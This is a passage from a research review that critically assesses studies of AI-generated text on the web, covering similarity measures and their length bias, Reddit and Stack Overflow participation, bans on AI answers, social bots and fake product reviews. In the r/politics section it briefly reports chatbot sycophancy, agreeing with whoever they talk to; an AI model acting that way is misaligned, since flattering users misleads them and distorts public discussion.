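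Comment length can also mislead in the other direction. Liu and Shu applied the same flawed measure to 575,000 answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. On two large technical sites, similarity jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release, but answers there had grown longer, and random answers of the same length produced an even larger jump.

### Length and the petitions

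The Change.org study could have the same problem, since the typical petition became 50% longer. Liu and Shu list it among the studies at risk in their census of 31 that measured homogenization with embeddings. They rated six of the 12 studies that followed text over time as medium risk or higher, and could not confirm that any of the 12 had adjusted similarity for length. The rating means only that the conditions for the error are present.

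The appendix to the petition study doesn't rule out the error. It reports similarity in a single table, which doesn't hold length fixed. The appendix does contain most of what a good check would need, because access to the tool had no significant effect on the length of petitions about government. Corpus and colleagues did not repeat the similarity analysis on those petitions. If similarity had risen as much among them, length could hardly be the cause.

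Length probably explains only part of the increase. The study used an OpenAI model that gave petitions an average similarity of 0.240, so differences in meaning could affect the scores more than in Liu's first analysis. Liu and Shu also repeated the cutting test with two models designed for comparing sentences. With mpnet, similarity stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 at every length. With BGE, it rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. If OpenAI's model is as sensitive to length as BGE, lengthening a petition from 110 to 164 words would add a little over 0.02, less than half of the 0.056 increase. This estimate is rough, and the true figure could be higher because the tool also replaced many very short petitions with ones of about 200 words. Recalculating the increase within length bands would show how much of it is due to length.

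### Similarity among new websites

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, examined whether websites are becoming more alike. They took 33 monthly samples of newly published websites from the Internet Archive. In the last sample, from May 2025, their detector classified about 35% of new sites as AI-written or AI-assisted. They then checked whether months with more AI text also differed in other ways.

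| Monthly measure | Correlation with AI text | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Share of sites with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Share of factual claims that were false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Similarity in style | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Dolezal and colleagues conclude that AI text is associated with a narrower range of meaning and a more cheerful tone, but they found no significant evidence of lower accuracy or less stylistic variety. Yet 83% of American adults in their survey agreed that distinct writing styles were disappearing as AI content spread.

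A correlation like this can't show that AI caused the change. The share of AI text rose for most of the period, so it will correlate with anything else that rose between 2022 and 2025. A stricter test would remove the trend from both series and check whether months with an unusually large share of AI text were also unusually uniform. Dolezal and colleagues report only the correlations between the raw monthly figures and had no comparison group of websites without AI.

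The null results for style and accuracy are also weaker than they look. With 33 months of data, the 95% interval for the correlation with style runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, so it includes the 0.47 found for meaning. The measure of style was overlap in three-character sequences, which may miss much of what readers would call style. For accuracy, 50 people checked claims from five articles each. That is at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month, so the monthly error rate will vary enough by chance to hide a real trend.

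Comparing AI sites directly with sites without AI avoids the problem of trends. The average similarity between two AI sites was 0.0701, 33% higher than the 0.0526 between two sites without AI. AI sites were also about twice as positive in tone. But AI may not be the cause of these differences, because people may use it mostly for certain kinds of page, such as marketing copy, which was already positive and repetitive long before ChatGPT.

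Even if AI texts are more alike, adding them doesn't necessarily make the web more uniform. When 35% of sites use AI, about 12% of pairs consist of two AI sites and 46% of one AI site and one without AI, so the mixed pairs affect average similarity more. If the mixed pairs have a similarity of 0.060, the overall average rises from 0.0526 to 0.058. If their similarity is 0.045, because AI sites differ from the rest of the web, the average falls to 0.051, and the web is more varied overall despite having a large group of fairly similar AI sites.

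Dolezal and colleagues suggest that the range of acceptable opinion online may be narrowing. Their measure can't support that claim, for the same reason that the two posts about Mill Lane scored 0.8.

### When AI supplies the ideas

Experiments can show whether AI causes variety to change, and they have found both increases and decreases. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. A random third worked alone, a third could request one story idea from the language model GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had access to AI.

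Raters scored the stories 5.4% higher for novelty when writers had access to one AI idea and 8.1% higher when they had access to five. The least creative writers gained the most. But the stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. Both increases are about a tenth of the full range among stories written without AI. Someone who reads many of these stories may start to notice the similarity.

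This result has held up fairly well. Liu and Shu measured the same stories with three newer or different embedding models and found increases of 0.29 to 0.50 SD for writers with one AI idea, compared with 0.56 SD in the published measure. But the AI-assisted stories were 10% to 17% longer. Controlling for length under the model from Liu's first analysis left an increase of 0.21 SD, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

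The same check also showed that a common correction for the shared part of embeddings can make a harm look like a benefit. The correction subtracts the average embedding and rescales what remains. When Liu and Shu applied it, AI-assisted stories appeared less alike than the others under all three models. These stories lie close to the average, so little remains after the subtraction, and the rescaling magnifies that remainder until it looks like variety.

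Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found an increase in variety with no such correction. More than 800 volunteers read examples of creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe, and then suggested their own. Depending on the condition, none, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT, and the rest came from earlier participants in the same condition. The researchers labelled the AI examples in some conditions.

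Participants who saw many AI examples did not produce more creative ideas individually, but their ideas differed more from one another, and this variety grew faster as the experiment went on. Seeing only a few AI examples had no such effect. Labeling the examples as AI-generated had no overall effect, so the extra variety did not depend on hiding their source.

The two experiments' results may differ because AI played a different role in each. Doshi and Hauser's writers all got starting ideas from the same model, and their stories became more like those ideas. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, people without AI examples saw only what others like them had just written, so a group could keep repeating the same few ideas. ChatGPT added ideas from outside the group. This suggests that AI could increase the variety of ideas in a small, closed discussion but reduce it in a large public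 one if everybody consults the same model.

The brainstorming experiment is closer to the case of undisclosed machine participants, because people in it read machine contributions mixed in with human ones. But thinking of uses for a shoe involves no loyalties, and the experiment used GPT-3.5, a version of ChatGPT that is long obsolete. More recent experiments have also found effects in different directions. A bot that added missing arguments broadened group chats about healthcare, while in the shape-naming game by Chen and colleagues, similarity rose or fell depending on the share of participants that were AI agents.

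### How readers see AI-assisted writers

AI can change how people's views come across even if the views themselves stay the same. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political proposals, list their reasons and write a paragraph giving their opinion. A chatbot then wrote another paragraph from one of these three inputs, and participants edited it until they felt it reflected their opinion.

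The writers edited the AI version 23% of the time, and most of those edits were minor. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes, without knowing that AI might be involved. The table gives the difference in ratings between the AI-assisted paragraphs and the same writers' own, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

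| How the writer or text seemed | Effect of AI assistance |
|---|---|
| Extreme in opinion | +4.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also saw the writers as more alike on 22 of the 29 attributes, partly because AI changed weak writing most. Writers who seemed unusually unsure in their own paragraphs gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed very sure gained 2.6. A reader of the AI versions would find it harder to tell who was convinced and who was undecided.

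Posts can therefore become more alike in tone while the opinions in them seem further apart. This happens when writers on both sides of an issue seem more extreme but all sound equally confident and pleasant. Readers of a forum full of such posts could come to think people are more divided than they are, while a similarity score might show only that the writing had become more alike.

Calling these changes distortions assumes that a person's own paragraph conveys their opinion accurately. The researchers mainly compared readers' impressions of two texts with each other, rather than with what the writer thinks. Some people write badly, and in just over half the cases where writers preferred the AI version, they said it was because it reflected their opinion better. But most writers said they would not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme, and few of them edited the text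 to prevent it.

In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warning them that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI text or preferred it. Instructing the chatbot to preserve the writer's position didn't reduce the problem either. Röttger and colleagues then had the chatbot write several versions and used a model trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's apparent position. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but it also made the text seem less confident and less clear. Writers preferred the AI version in 49% of cases, down from 59%, so a company that wants people to use its writing tool has little reason to adopt this method.

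Further experiments tested how these impressions affect readers. In a game with real money, readers entrusted AI-assisted writers with 1.6 pence more out of 20 than unassisted writers. AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale. Most experiments have found that people trust AI users less when they know about the AI, so writers who don't disclose it seem to benefit both from avoiding that loss of trust and from having more polished writing.

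The gain in trust and persuasion was largest where AI had most changed readers' impression of the writer. Röttger and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the distortion itself drives trust and persuasion. Another possible explanation is that AI changes weak paragraphs most, and that weak paragraphs are easy to improve on. The researchers can't rule this out because they did not randomly assign the amount of distortion.

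The same design could measure whether readers get a false picture of public opinion. The writers all rated their agreement with each proposal, so the true spread of their views is known. Researchers could show one group of readers twenty of the writers' own paragraphs and another group the AI-assisted versions of those paragraphs. They could then ask both groups what share of the writers agree and how strongly, and compare the answers with the writers' ratings.

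## Participation and tone on platforms since chatbots arrived

Experiments show how readers react to AI text that researchers give them. To find out whether real forums have changed, researchers mostly compare archived posts from the months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with those from the months after. The archives hold millions of posts by people who behaved naturally because they weren't in a study. But ChatGPT's release changed several things at once, including making undisclosed machine participants cheaper to run and giving everyone somewhere else to ask questions.

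### People who leave and people who are driven out

Suppose that posts on a gardening forum fall from 1,000 a month to 900. Some members may now ask a chatbot about their tomatoes, which economists call substitution. Others may have noticed that many replies sounded robotic and given up. Only the second group has left because of machine participants, but a missing post looks the same in either case. Machines can also hide part of the loss. If people write 150 fewer posts and machines add 50, the count is still 900:

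change in posts = machine posts added − posts lost to chatbots − posts lost because machines are present

Researchers can't determine three unknowns from total activity alone. Records that separate questions from answers would help, because someone who asks a chatbot instead has less reason to post questions but can still answer other people's, while someone who is tired of bots would presumably do less of both.

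People's own accounts suggest that substitution is common. For *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 217 people, who said they increasingly used AI for convenience but still took complex or sensitive questions to other people. The researchers recruited partly through Reddit and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, so they will have missed many people who had left those sites.

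### Slant and hostility on r/politics

Political comments on Reddit became more partisan but less hostile after ChatGPT's release, according to *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors on the forum r/politics. Their difference-in-differences design compares the change around 30 November 2022 with the change around the same date in 2021, using the previous winter as the control group.

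The researchers scored each comment's slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by looking for phrases that one party used more in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "gas prices" for Republicans. They then classed commenters as liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning by their average score from June to November 2021. Relative to the previous winter, liberal-leaning commenters moved 0.0030 to the left and conservative-leaning commenters 0.0026 to the right.

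Both of these shifts are below 0.1 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues describe them as enough to push a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, which makes them sound larger than they are. At least half of all comments score zero, so even a tiny shift moves the median comment past many others.

The published coefficients also reveal when the movement happened. In this table, a minus sign means a move to the left.

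| Authors | Change after 30 November 2021 | Change after 30 November 2022 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Slant hardly changed in the winter of ChatGPT's release. Nearly all of the effect comes from the winter before, when both groups moved towards the centre, probably because of how the researchers classed authors. An author who mentioned gun violence once, in October 2021, counts as liberal-leaning because of that comment, which also makes the author's autumn score in the control year liberal. When the author writes about something else in December, the score returns to zero. This is regression to the mean. The classification period had ended long before autumn 2022, so there was no such drop that winter, and the comparison makes its absence look like polarization.

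This would also explain why the effect was about four times as large among infrequent commenters, whom Wang and colleagues take to be the heavier users of ChatGPT. When an author has written only a few comments, one stray phrase counts for more. The evidence that this group used AI has the same weakness. Compared with the previous winter, infrequent commenters' posts were about three words longer, and a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 rated them less human. But the posts barely changed in length after ChatGPT's release, and the detector rated them slightly more human than before it.

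Other cutoff dates give effects of similar size in the opposite direction. With the cutoff a year earlier, liberal-leaning authors moved 0.0033 to the right and conservative-leaning ones 0.0030 to the left. With a cutoff six months before the release, the figures were 0.0036 and 0.0020. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that no polarizing trend existed beforehand. More worryingly, the method may produce effects this large without ChatGPT. The directions also fit this explanation, since authors look most partisan in the months used to classify them.

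The proposed link to AI is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever they are talking to. Wang and colleagues found that "LLM-assisted" replies leaned towards the slant of the post they answered, but they gave this label to the 30% of comments that looked least human. La Cava and colleagues flagged little more than 1% of longer comments on r/politics even in the peak month, so people probably wrote most of the "LLM-assisted" replies. A person who repeats a post's phrases in a reply would produce the same pattern.

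The fall in hostility is more credible. The researchers didn't sort authors by hostility, and the fall happened in the winter of ChatGPT's release and not the winter before. But it is very small, about 0.03 SD on a measure of how close a comment's wording is to the word "hate". Toxicity fell by less than 0.01 SD, which is not significant at the 5% level.

The US midterm elections on 8 November 2022 are an obvious alternative explanation, because the months before ChatGPT's release included a national campaign and the previous autumn did not. The published tests using other dates cover slant but not hostility. Comments classed as human also became less hostile. The researchers suggest that people had picked up the politeness of AI comments, but the end of an election campaign would have the same effect.

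### Requests for advice on Reddit

A control group from the same months accounts for elections and other events better than a baseline from a previous year does. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 communities where a chatbot could plausibly answer users' questions, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities such as r/knitting. They counted posts from December 2021 to May 2022 and from December 2022 to May 2023.

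Posts in the informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3.4% fall to a roughly 14% rise. The interval excludes the 8.3% decline that Gao and Hahn (2025) reported for 17 Reddit advice communities compared with the same communities a year earlier.

Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. For informational communities, the average result was close to zero, as it should be. In six "curiosity" communities, such as r/explainlikeimfive, posts fell by 18.3% relative to hobby communities after ChatGPT's release (p = 0.002). But the average fall at the earlier dates was also 18%, because these communities had been shrinking at that rate for at least five years. The fall after ChatGPT's release is therefore not clear evidence that people switched to chatbots.

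The estimates for the earlier dates are reason for a little caution about the main result as well. For informational communities, they ranged from a 12% fall to a 10% rise, a somewhat wider spread than the published confidence interval implies. A rough interval based on that spread would rule out declines of more than about 7%, so it would only narrowly exclude an 8.3% decline.

The number of posts could also have held steady because machine posts replaced those of people who left. Ibrahim and Zaki calculated that their interval would exclude an 8.3% decline unless extra machine posts made up at least about 5.1% of posts in informational communities. To look for these posts, they ran Fast-DetectGPT on 274,411 posts from 2021–22 and 2024–25. They compared average scores instead of labelling each post as human or AI, so constant detector errors cancelled out.

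Four language models wrote posts to match 300 real ones, so that scores could be converted into shares of AI posts. The AI posts scored 1.56 to 2.48 units higher than the human posts, depending on the model. Between the two periods, the average score in informational communities rose by 0.053 units relative to hobby communities. Dividing 0.053 by 2.48 and by 1.56 gives an increase in the share of AI posts of 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points relative to hobby communities.

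The estimated share of machine posts is below 5.1%, but the confidence intervals reach as high as 6.5%, and only the calibration with GPT-4o's posts excludes 5.1%. If human posts had fallen by 8.3%, machine posts would have to make up far more of the total, nearly 13%, to produce the central estimate of a 5.1% rise. A large hidden exit from these particular communities is therefore unlikely.

The evidence on comments is much weaker, and comments matter more here because machines mostly join discussions by replying. Fast-DetectGPT detected GPT-4o's replies fairly well, but for the hardest of the four models to detect, it scored a machine reply above a human one only 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A second detector, Binoculars, also detected Claude Sonnet 4's replies but still performed poorly on those of DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2. Binoculars found no increase in machine comments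 in informational communities, with an interval from −3.0 to +2.2 percentage points if the comments resembled GPT-4o's. Replies from models that both detectors miss could have increased without affecting this result.

The comparison also cannot detect anything that affected both kinds of community equally. If undisclosed AI participants had driven 5% of people out of r/legaladvice and r/knitting alike, the difference between the two groups would be zero.

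Later years are harder to interpret. By 2024–25, informational communities had gained 24% relative to hobby communities, but Google had also signed a licensing deal with Reddit and started showing AI summaries above its search results. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, studied 105,012 Reddit communities and found that these summaries increased comments by 12% but did not detectably change posts. Events unrelated to chatbots can have even larger effects. In the summer of 2023, when many communities restricted posting to protest Reddit's new charges for data access, the gap between informational and hobby communities widened to about 40%.

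### The decline of Stack Overflow

New questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell 76%, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024, according to an informal count cited by Pang and colleagues. That count has no comparison group. Estimates with one are smaller and cover shorter periods.

| Where | Compared with | Change in posts |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two maths sites | −15.6% on average, about −25% by the end of April 2023 |
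| 17 Reddit advice communities | The same communities a year earlier | −8.3% |
| 26 Reddit informational communities | 90 hobby communities in the same months | +5.1% |

The Stack Overflow estimate comes from *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023). Ibrahim and Zaki object that, because it compares Stack Overflow with other websites, the estimate includes the effects of anything else that affected only Stack Overflow. They also think chatbots may really have affected Stack Overflow more than other platforms, because its strict posting rules make a chatbot more attractive to someone whose question might break them. Subject matter is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found declines on Stack Overflow but not in Reddit's communities for developers.

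Undisclosed AI participants seem to have caused little of this decline. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* found that votes on posts stayed fairly stable, and interprets this as a sign that the posts' quality hadn't changed much. If bad AI answers had been driving people away, votes would probably have fallen first. Stack Overflow also banned AI answers within a week of ChatGPT's release, so a before-and-after comparison of the site measures the combined effect of the chatbot and the ban.

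### AI writing and engagement on LinkedIn

People may welcome undisclosed AI text. Wu and colleagues compared LinkedIn posts by the same author and found that an increase of 0.1 in a post's AI score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. The median post had about 70, so the difference is roughly one extra reaction or comment.

Ten features of the posts accounted for 92% of this association. Length explained 60%, and having fewer links explained another 34%. Once the researchers held all ten constant, they found no clear association between AI writing and total engagement, though a small association with comments remained.

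AI may have caused the extra engagement by making posts longer, if readers respond to longer posts. But authors may also have put more effort into the posts they cared about most, writing at greater length and asking a chatbot to polish the result, and those posts might have done well anyway. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their study is correlational and that a third factor may explain the results.

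The researchers also followed 44,936 authors over time. In the second half of their posting history, authors whose AI scores rose by at least 0.1 got 5.6% more engagement per post and posted 10.7% more often. The increase in posting is less convincing as an effect of AI because authors whose scores fell by the same amount also posted 4.5% more often, while those whose scores barely changed posted 5.7% less. If AI were the main reason for the extra posts, authors who cut back on it should not have increased their posting more than those whose use stayed the same. Starting a business or looking for a job might change both how people write and how often they post.

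Wu and colleagues counted comments without checking who wrote them, so some of the extra engagement could be machines replying to machines.

### When communities ban AI answers

Bans come closer to isolating the effect of machine text, because they change what people may post but leave chatbots available to everyone. Within about four months of ChatGPT's release, 18 communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, banned AI answers. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, matched 15 of these communities with 85 that had no ban.

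After a ban on AI answers, questions rose by about 13%, while the share that got an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from about 17%. Both changes came from communities outside science and technology, where questions rose by about 25% and the share with quick accepted answers fell by 6.7 points. These results suggest that AI answers, or the suspicion of them, had discouraged some people from asking but had helped others get answers quickly.

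These results depend partly on the method. Because communities introduced bans at different times, Ma and colleagues also used an estimator that compares each community only with those that had no ban yet. With this estimator, they found no significant effect across all communities, but outside science and technology they still estimated an 18% increase in questions and an 11-point fall in quick accepted answers. The data cover only 19 weeks, and a typical community had about five weeks of data before its ban.

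Ma and colleagues suggest that people asked more questions because they distrusted AI answers and because they wanted contact with humans. Their data support the first reason. Questions rose by about 25% in communities where ChatGPT answered badly when tested, and by a statistically insignificant 6% where it answered well. The evidence for the second reason is less clear. Questions rose significantly, by about 12%, in communities with more social questions, but the estimate for less social communities was slightly higher, at 15%, and too imprecise to be significant.

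Announcing the ban may have done more to increase questions than removing AI answers did. A detector flagged only 3.6% of answers across the whole sample, which seems too few for their removal alone to bring in a quarter more questions. The detector will have missed some AI answers, and moderators also have trouble spotting them. *SOGPTSpotter* (2026) presents a detector built for Stack Overflow because AI answers remained hard to identify there despite the ban. Still, if a promise of human answers is enough to reassure people, part of the harm came from suspicion rather than from the AI answers themselves.

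Wang and Zheng's (2024) study of Stack Overflow's own ban found the opposite, with both questions and answers falling afterwards. That ban came so soon after ChatGPT's release that users turning to ChatGPT instead could easily explain the fall in questions.

Reddit could provide many more bans to study. In the first of two surveys, *AI Rules?* (2024) found rules on AI in 8.4% of the largest 1% of communities. By the second survey, more communities of every size had them. Rules were rarer in small communities, so researchers would have to compare communities of similar size. They should also count the people a ban drives out. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) reports that newcomers who broke rules against posting AI images were less likely to stay, but people who ignore a forum's rules may not have planned to stay.

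Rules that cover a whole platform are less useful for research. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, found that just over two thirds of 40 large platforms had explicit policies on AI content by mid-2025. If such a policy applies to every user from the same day, researchers have no control group on that platform.

### Contact with bots, purges and verification

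*Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) matched Twitter users who had interacted with bots during the Extinction Rebellion climate protests of late 2019 with similar users who hadn't. The first group's later tweets were more negative, but their engagement with the protests didn't change. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) reports that during the Black Lives Matter protests, communities with more contact between bots and people developed sparser connections among the people. The association shrinks across the study's five models and is not statistically significant in the last.

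Neither study assigned contact with bots at random, so people who argued with a bot may already have been in a worse mood than those who scrolled past it. The bots of 2019 were also much cruder than current ones. People today might react less because they don't notice the bot, or more because it argues better.

A purge of bot accounts would give a sharper comparison, but only if researchers count only posts written by people. In an invented example, machines write 500 of a forum's 10,000 monthly posts. The forum deletes the machine accounts, and its real members respond by posting 3% more, which brings the total to 9,500 × 1.03 = 9,785. Anyone counting all posts would conclude that the purge had reduced participation by about 2%.

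Counting only the accounts that survived the purge, both before and after it, would give the correct 3%. This method doesn't work when a forum starts verifying its members, because some of the accounts that disappear are run by machines and others belong to people who would rather leave than show identification. Researchers would need an estimate, made before verification began, of how many of the lost accounts were human.

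## Reviews and planted recommendations

Product reviews are a better place to look for harm from misleading posts than counts of forum posts, which can show whether people still take part but not whether they were misled. A laboratory can test a vacuum cleaner, unlike an opinion on immigration, and someone who buys a bad vacuum cleaner because of a fake review loses money. Researchers can therefore measure the harm as money lost, a rise in complaints or returns, or the share of people who chose a worse product than they otherwise would have. Sellers were also buying fake reviews long before ChatGPT, which gives researchers a benchmark for how much damage people do without AI.

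### The trade in bought reviews

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. Between October 2019 and June 2020, they found about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews, then tracked the products' ratings and sales. In a typical deal, the reviewer bought the product, posted a five-star review and got a refund through PayPal. Sellers of about 15% of the products also paid a commission, averaging $6.24.

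Once recruiting began, the average rating of new reviews rose by about 0.11 stars, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and sales rose from around 16 units a week to 20. But sellers tended to cut prices and advertise more at the same time, so the reviews may not have caused the whole increase.

In mid-March 2020, Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products began recruiting reviewers around that date, so those products got little or no boost. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used these products as a comparison group for the other 1,307. Relative to this group, the sales rank of the other products fell by about 31% (95% confidence interval 14% to 45%). Rank 1 is the best seller, so a fall in rank means more sales, though not necessarily 31% more.

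The purge coincided with the start of the pandemic, when people's shopping changed abruptly. The analysis removes changes that affected all products equally, and it finds no effect when the purge is falsely dated four weeks earlier or later, which is reassuring. Still, the comparison group is weak because it has only 74 products, all of which began recruiting in the same unusual month.

Higher sales harm buyers only if the products are worse than the alternatives. The evidence mostly suggests that they are, although in theory good but unknown products could gain most from bought reviews, which would then work much like advertising. After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, the share of one-star reviews rose, and for products that had been on sale for less than 60 days it passed 20% within two months. Some of this rise occurs simply because the bought five-star reviews stop arriving. But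 ratings also ended up lower than when recruiting began, which is harder to explain that way.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews. It took over 100 days on average, and most campaigns lasted less than a month.

### How much a misled buyer loses

Akesson, Hahn and colleagues estimated the monetary cost of bad choices in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023), using a February 2020 experiment with 10,000 British adults. Participants chose one of five equally priced headphones, dashboard cameras or cordless vacuum cleaners on a site that looked like Amazon. A few won the product they had picked, and the chance of winning gave participants a reason to choose carefully. The consumer organisation Which? had tested all the products and rated one in each set of five a "Best Buy" and another a "Don't Buy", but participants didn't see these ratings.

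In the group that saw only genuine ratings and reviews, about 10.5% picked the Don't Buy product, the worst on the page. Raising its rating to 4.8 stars increased that share by 5.8 percentage points, and adding fake written reviews increased it by about 6 more. Together, the fake rating and reviews roughly doubled demand for the product.

Another group saw much clumsier fakes. Some of the reviewers admitted that the seller had offered them money, and two reviews were about face cream instead of the vacuum cleaner being sold. These worked about as well as the more careful fakes. This suggests that better prose from a language model may not make fake reviews much more persuasive, though it might still help them get past a platform's filters.

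To put a dollar value on people's choices, Akesson and colleagues gave another 1,000 people full information about the products and asked for the most they would pay. People bought a product only if a randomly drawn price was no higher than their answer, so they had no reason to overstate or understate it. By this measure, inflated stars and fake text together cost consumers about $0.12 for every dollar spent. The loss was $0.13 among people who trusted reviews and $0.08 among those who did not, so distrusting reviews offered only partial protection.

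A warning banner with tips on spotting fakes reduced the loss by about 44%. It led some people to choose a mediocre product instead of the worst one, but it didn't increase the number who chose the best one.

The 12 cents is an average over everyone who saw the fakes, and most of them would have chosen the same product anyway. Dividing it by the 12-point shift in choices implies that each person who switched lost about the full price of the product. That seems high for a product that still works, so the estimate may depend heavily on how people reacted to the full information. Participants also had to choose one of the five products, whereas real shoppers can buy nothing.

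### From fake reviews to a loss per buyer

The share of fake reviews on a site doesn't by itself determine how much buyers lose, because it matters which products have them. If a share f of a product's reviews are fake and all of those give five stars, then

displayed rating = genuine rating + f × (5 − genuine rating)

Suppose a $40 pair of headphones deserves 3.5 stars, but 40% of its reviews are fake five-star reviews. Its displayed rating will be 3.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 4.1 stars. Akesson and colleagues found that an extra star raised demand for the bad product in their study by 38%, so an extra 0.6 stars might raise it by about 23%. If 10 in 100 shoppers would have bought the headphones without the fake reviews, another 2.3 now do. If each of those additional buyers loses $20 (an invented figure), the average loss is $0.46 per shopper who sees the headphones.

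The next step is to estimate how many such products a buyer sees. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, cite a UK government study from 2023 that put the share of fake reviews on third-party shopping platforms at one in ten or more. If 10% of all reviews are fake, and the fakes are concentrated on products where they make up 40%, then a quarter of products have them. A page of five products includes 1.25 of these on average:

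expected loss = 1.25 × 0.023 × $20 ≈ $0.57 per buyer

This is 1.4% of the price. The estimate leaves out the effect of the fake text, which would increase the loss, and competition for customers among manipulated products, which would reduce it. If the same 10% were spread evenly over all products, a 3.5-star product would gain 0.15 stars and a 4.5-star one 0.05. Their order would hardly change, so buyers would lose very little.

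The loss is much smaller than Akesson and colleagues' 12% mainly because their fake reviews raised ratings by an extreme amount. By the formula above, a product would need about 88% fake reviews to gain as many stars.

Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, used a full economic model of Amazon to estimate a net loss of about $0.24, or 1% of the median purchase price. This is close to 1.4% partly by luck, since the $20 is invented, but a loss of around 1% seems more plausible for ordinary shopping than one of 12%.

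The model also separates two harms that are hard to tell apart on a forum. Misinformation leads people to buy worse products, and mistrust leads them to discount honest ratings. Shoppers had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews were but were bad at telling which products had them. Misinformation caused most of the harm. Mistrust also led to mistakes, but sellers who could no longer rely on their ratings had to compete on price, and the lower prices offset much of the loss to buyers. A debate forum has no prices, so its members get no similar compensation when they stop trusting each other.

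Gandhi and colleagues calculated in 2024 that Amazon would lose slightly by eliminating fake reviews, but in the 2025 version of their paper they concluded that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. The platform's incentive to remove fake reviews is therefore less certain than the harm to buyers.

### Real customers and invented ones

A customer who uses a chatbot to edit a complaint about a broken kettle is still describing a real experience, but a review from an invented customer is not, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The reviewers from the Facebook groups fit neither description, because they were real people who bought the product and took money for their opinions.

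| Who posts the review | What a text detector does | What a purchase check does |
|---|---|---|
| Real customer with an AI draft | May flag an honest review | Accepts it |
| Invented customer with AI text | May flag it | Blocks it, unless someone buys the product |
| Paid buyer who writes the review | Usually misses it | Accepts it |

Purchase checks are useful against invented customers but not against bribed ones. Of the reviews that Amazon deleted from the products in the Facebook groups, 98% came from verified purchases.

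This also limits how much AI can reduce the cost of faking. Most of the cost of a bought Amazon review was refunding the reviewer for the product, which averaged about $33, and a review written by a language model still requires a purchase. Writing the text is a larger part of the work on sites that let anyone post, so AI should make more difference there.

Readers can't reliably spot AI-written reviews. Meng and colleagues showed 288 British adults 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and 25 that OpenAI's o1 model had written under instructions to include typos and slang. Participants were right 50.8% of the time. They called 35.8% of the AI reviews fake and 34.2% of the real ones.

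They were more suspicious of enthusiastic reviews, so they caught enthusiastic fakes more often than critical ones. Seven chatbots did no better overall. The model that had written the fakes recognised one in 75 attempts.

The test covers one type of product and only 25 fake reviews, and participants couldn't see the reviewer's other activity, which a platform can check. Some of the "real" reviews may also have been bought. But even if a fairly large share of the labels were wrong, correcting them would not show that participants could tell real reviews from fake ones.

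No comparable study gives a reliable figure for how many reviews AI writes. The review site Trustpilot reports removing about 6% of reviews as fake, a share that has stayed fairly stable from year to year. That could mean AI hasn't led to a large increase in fake reviews, or that the filters miss the new ones.

### One-star reviews after new model releases

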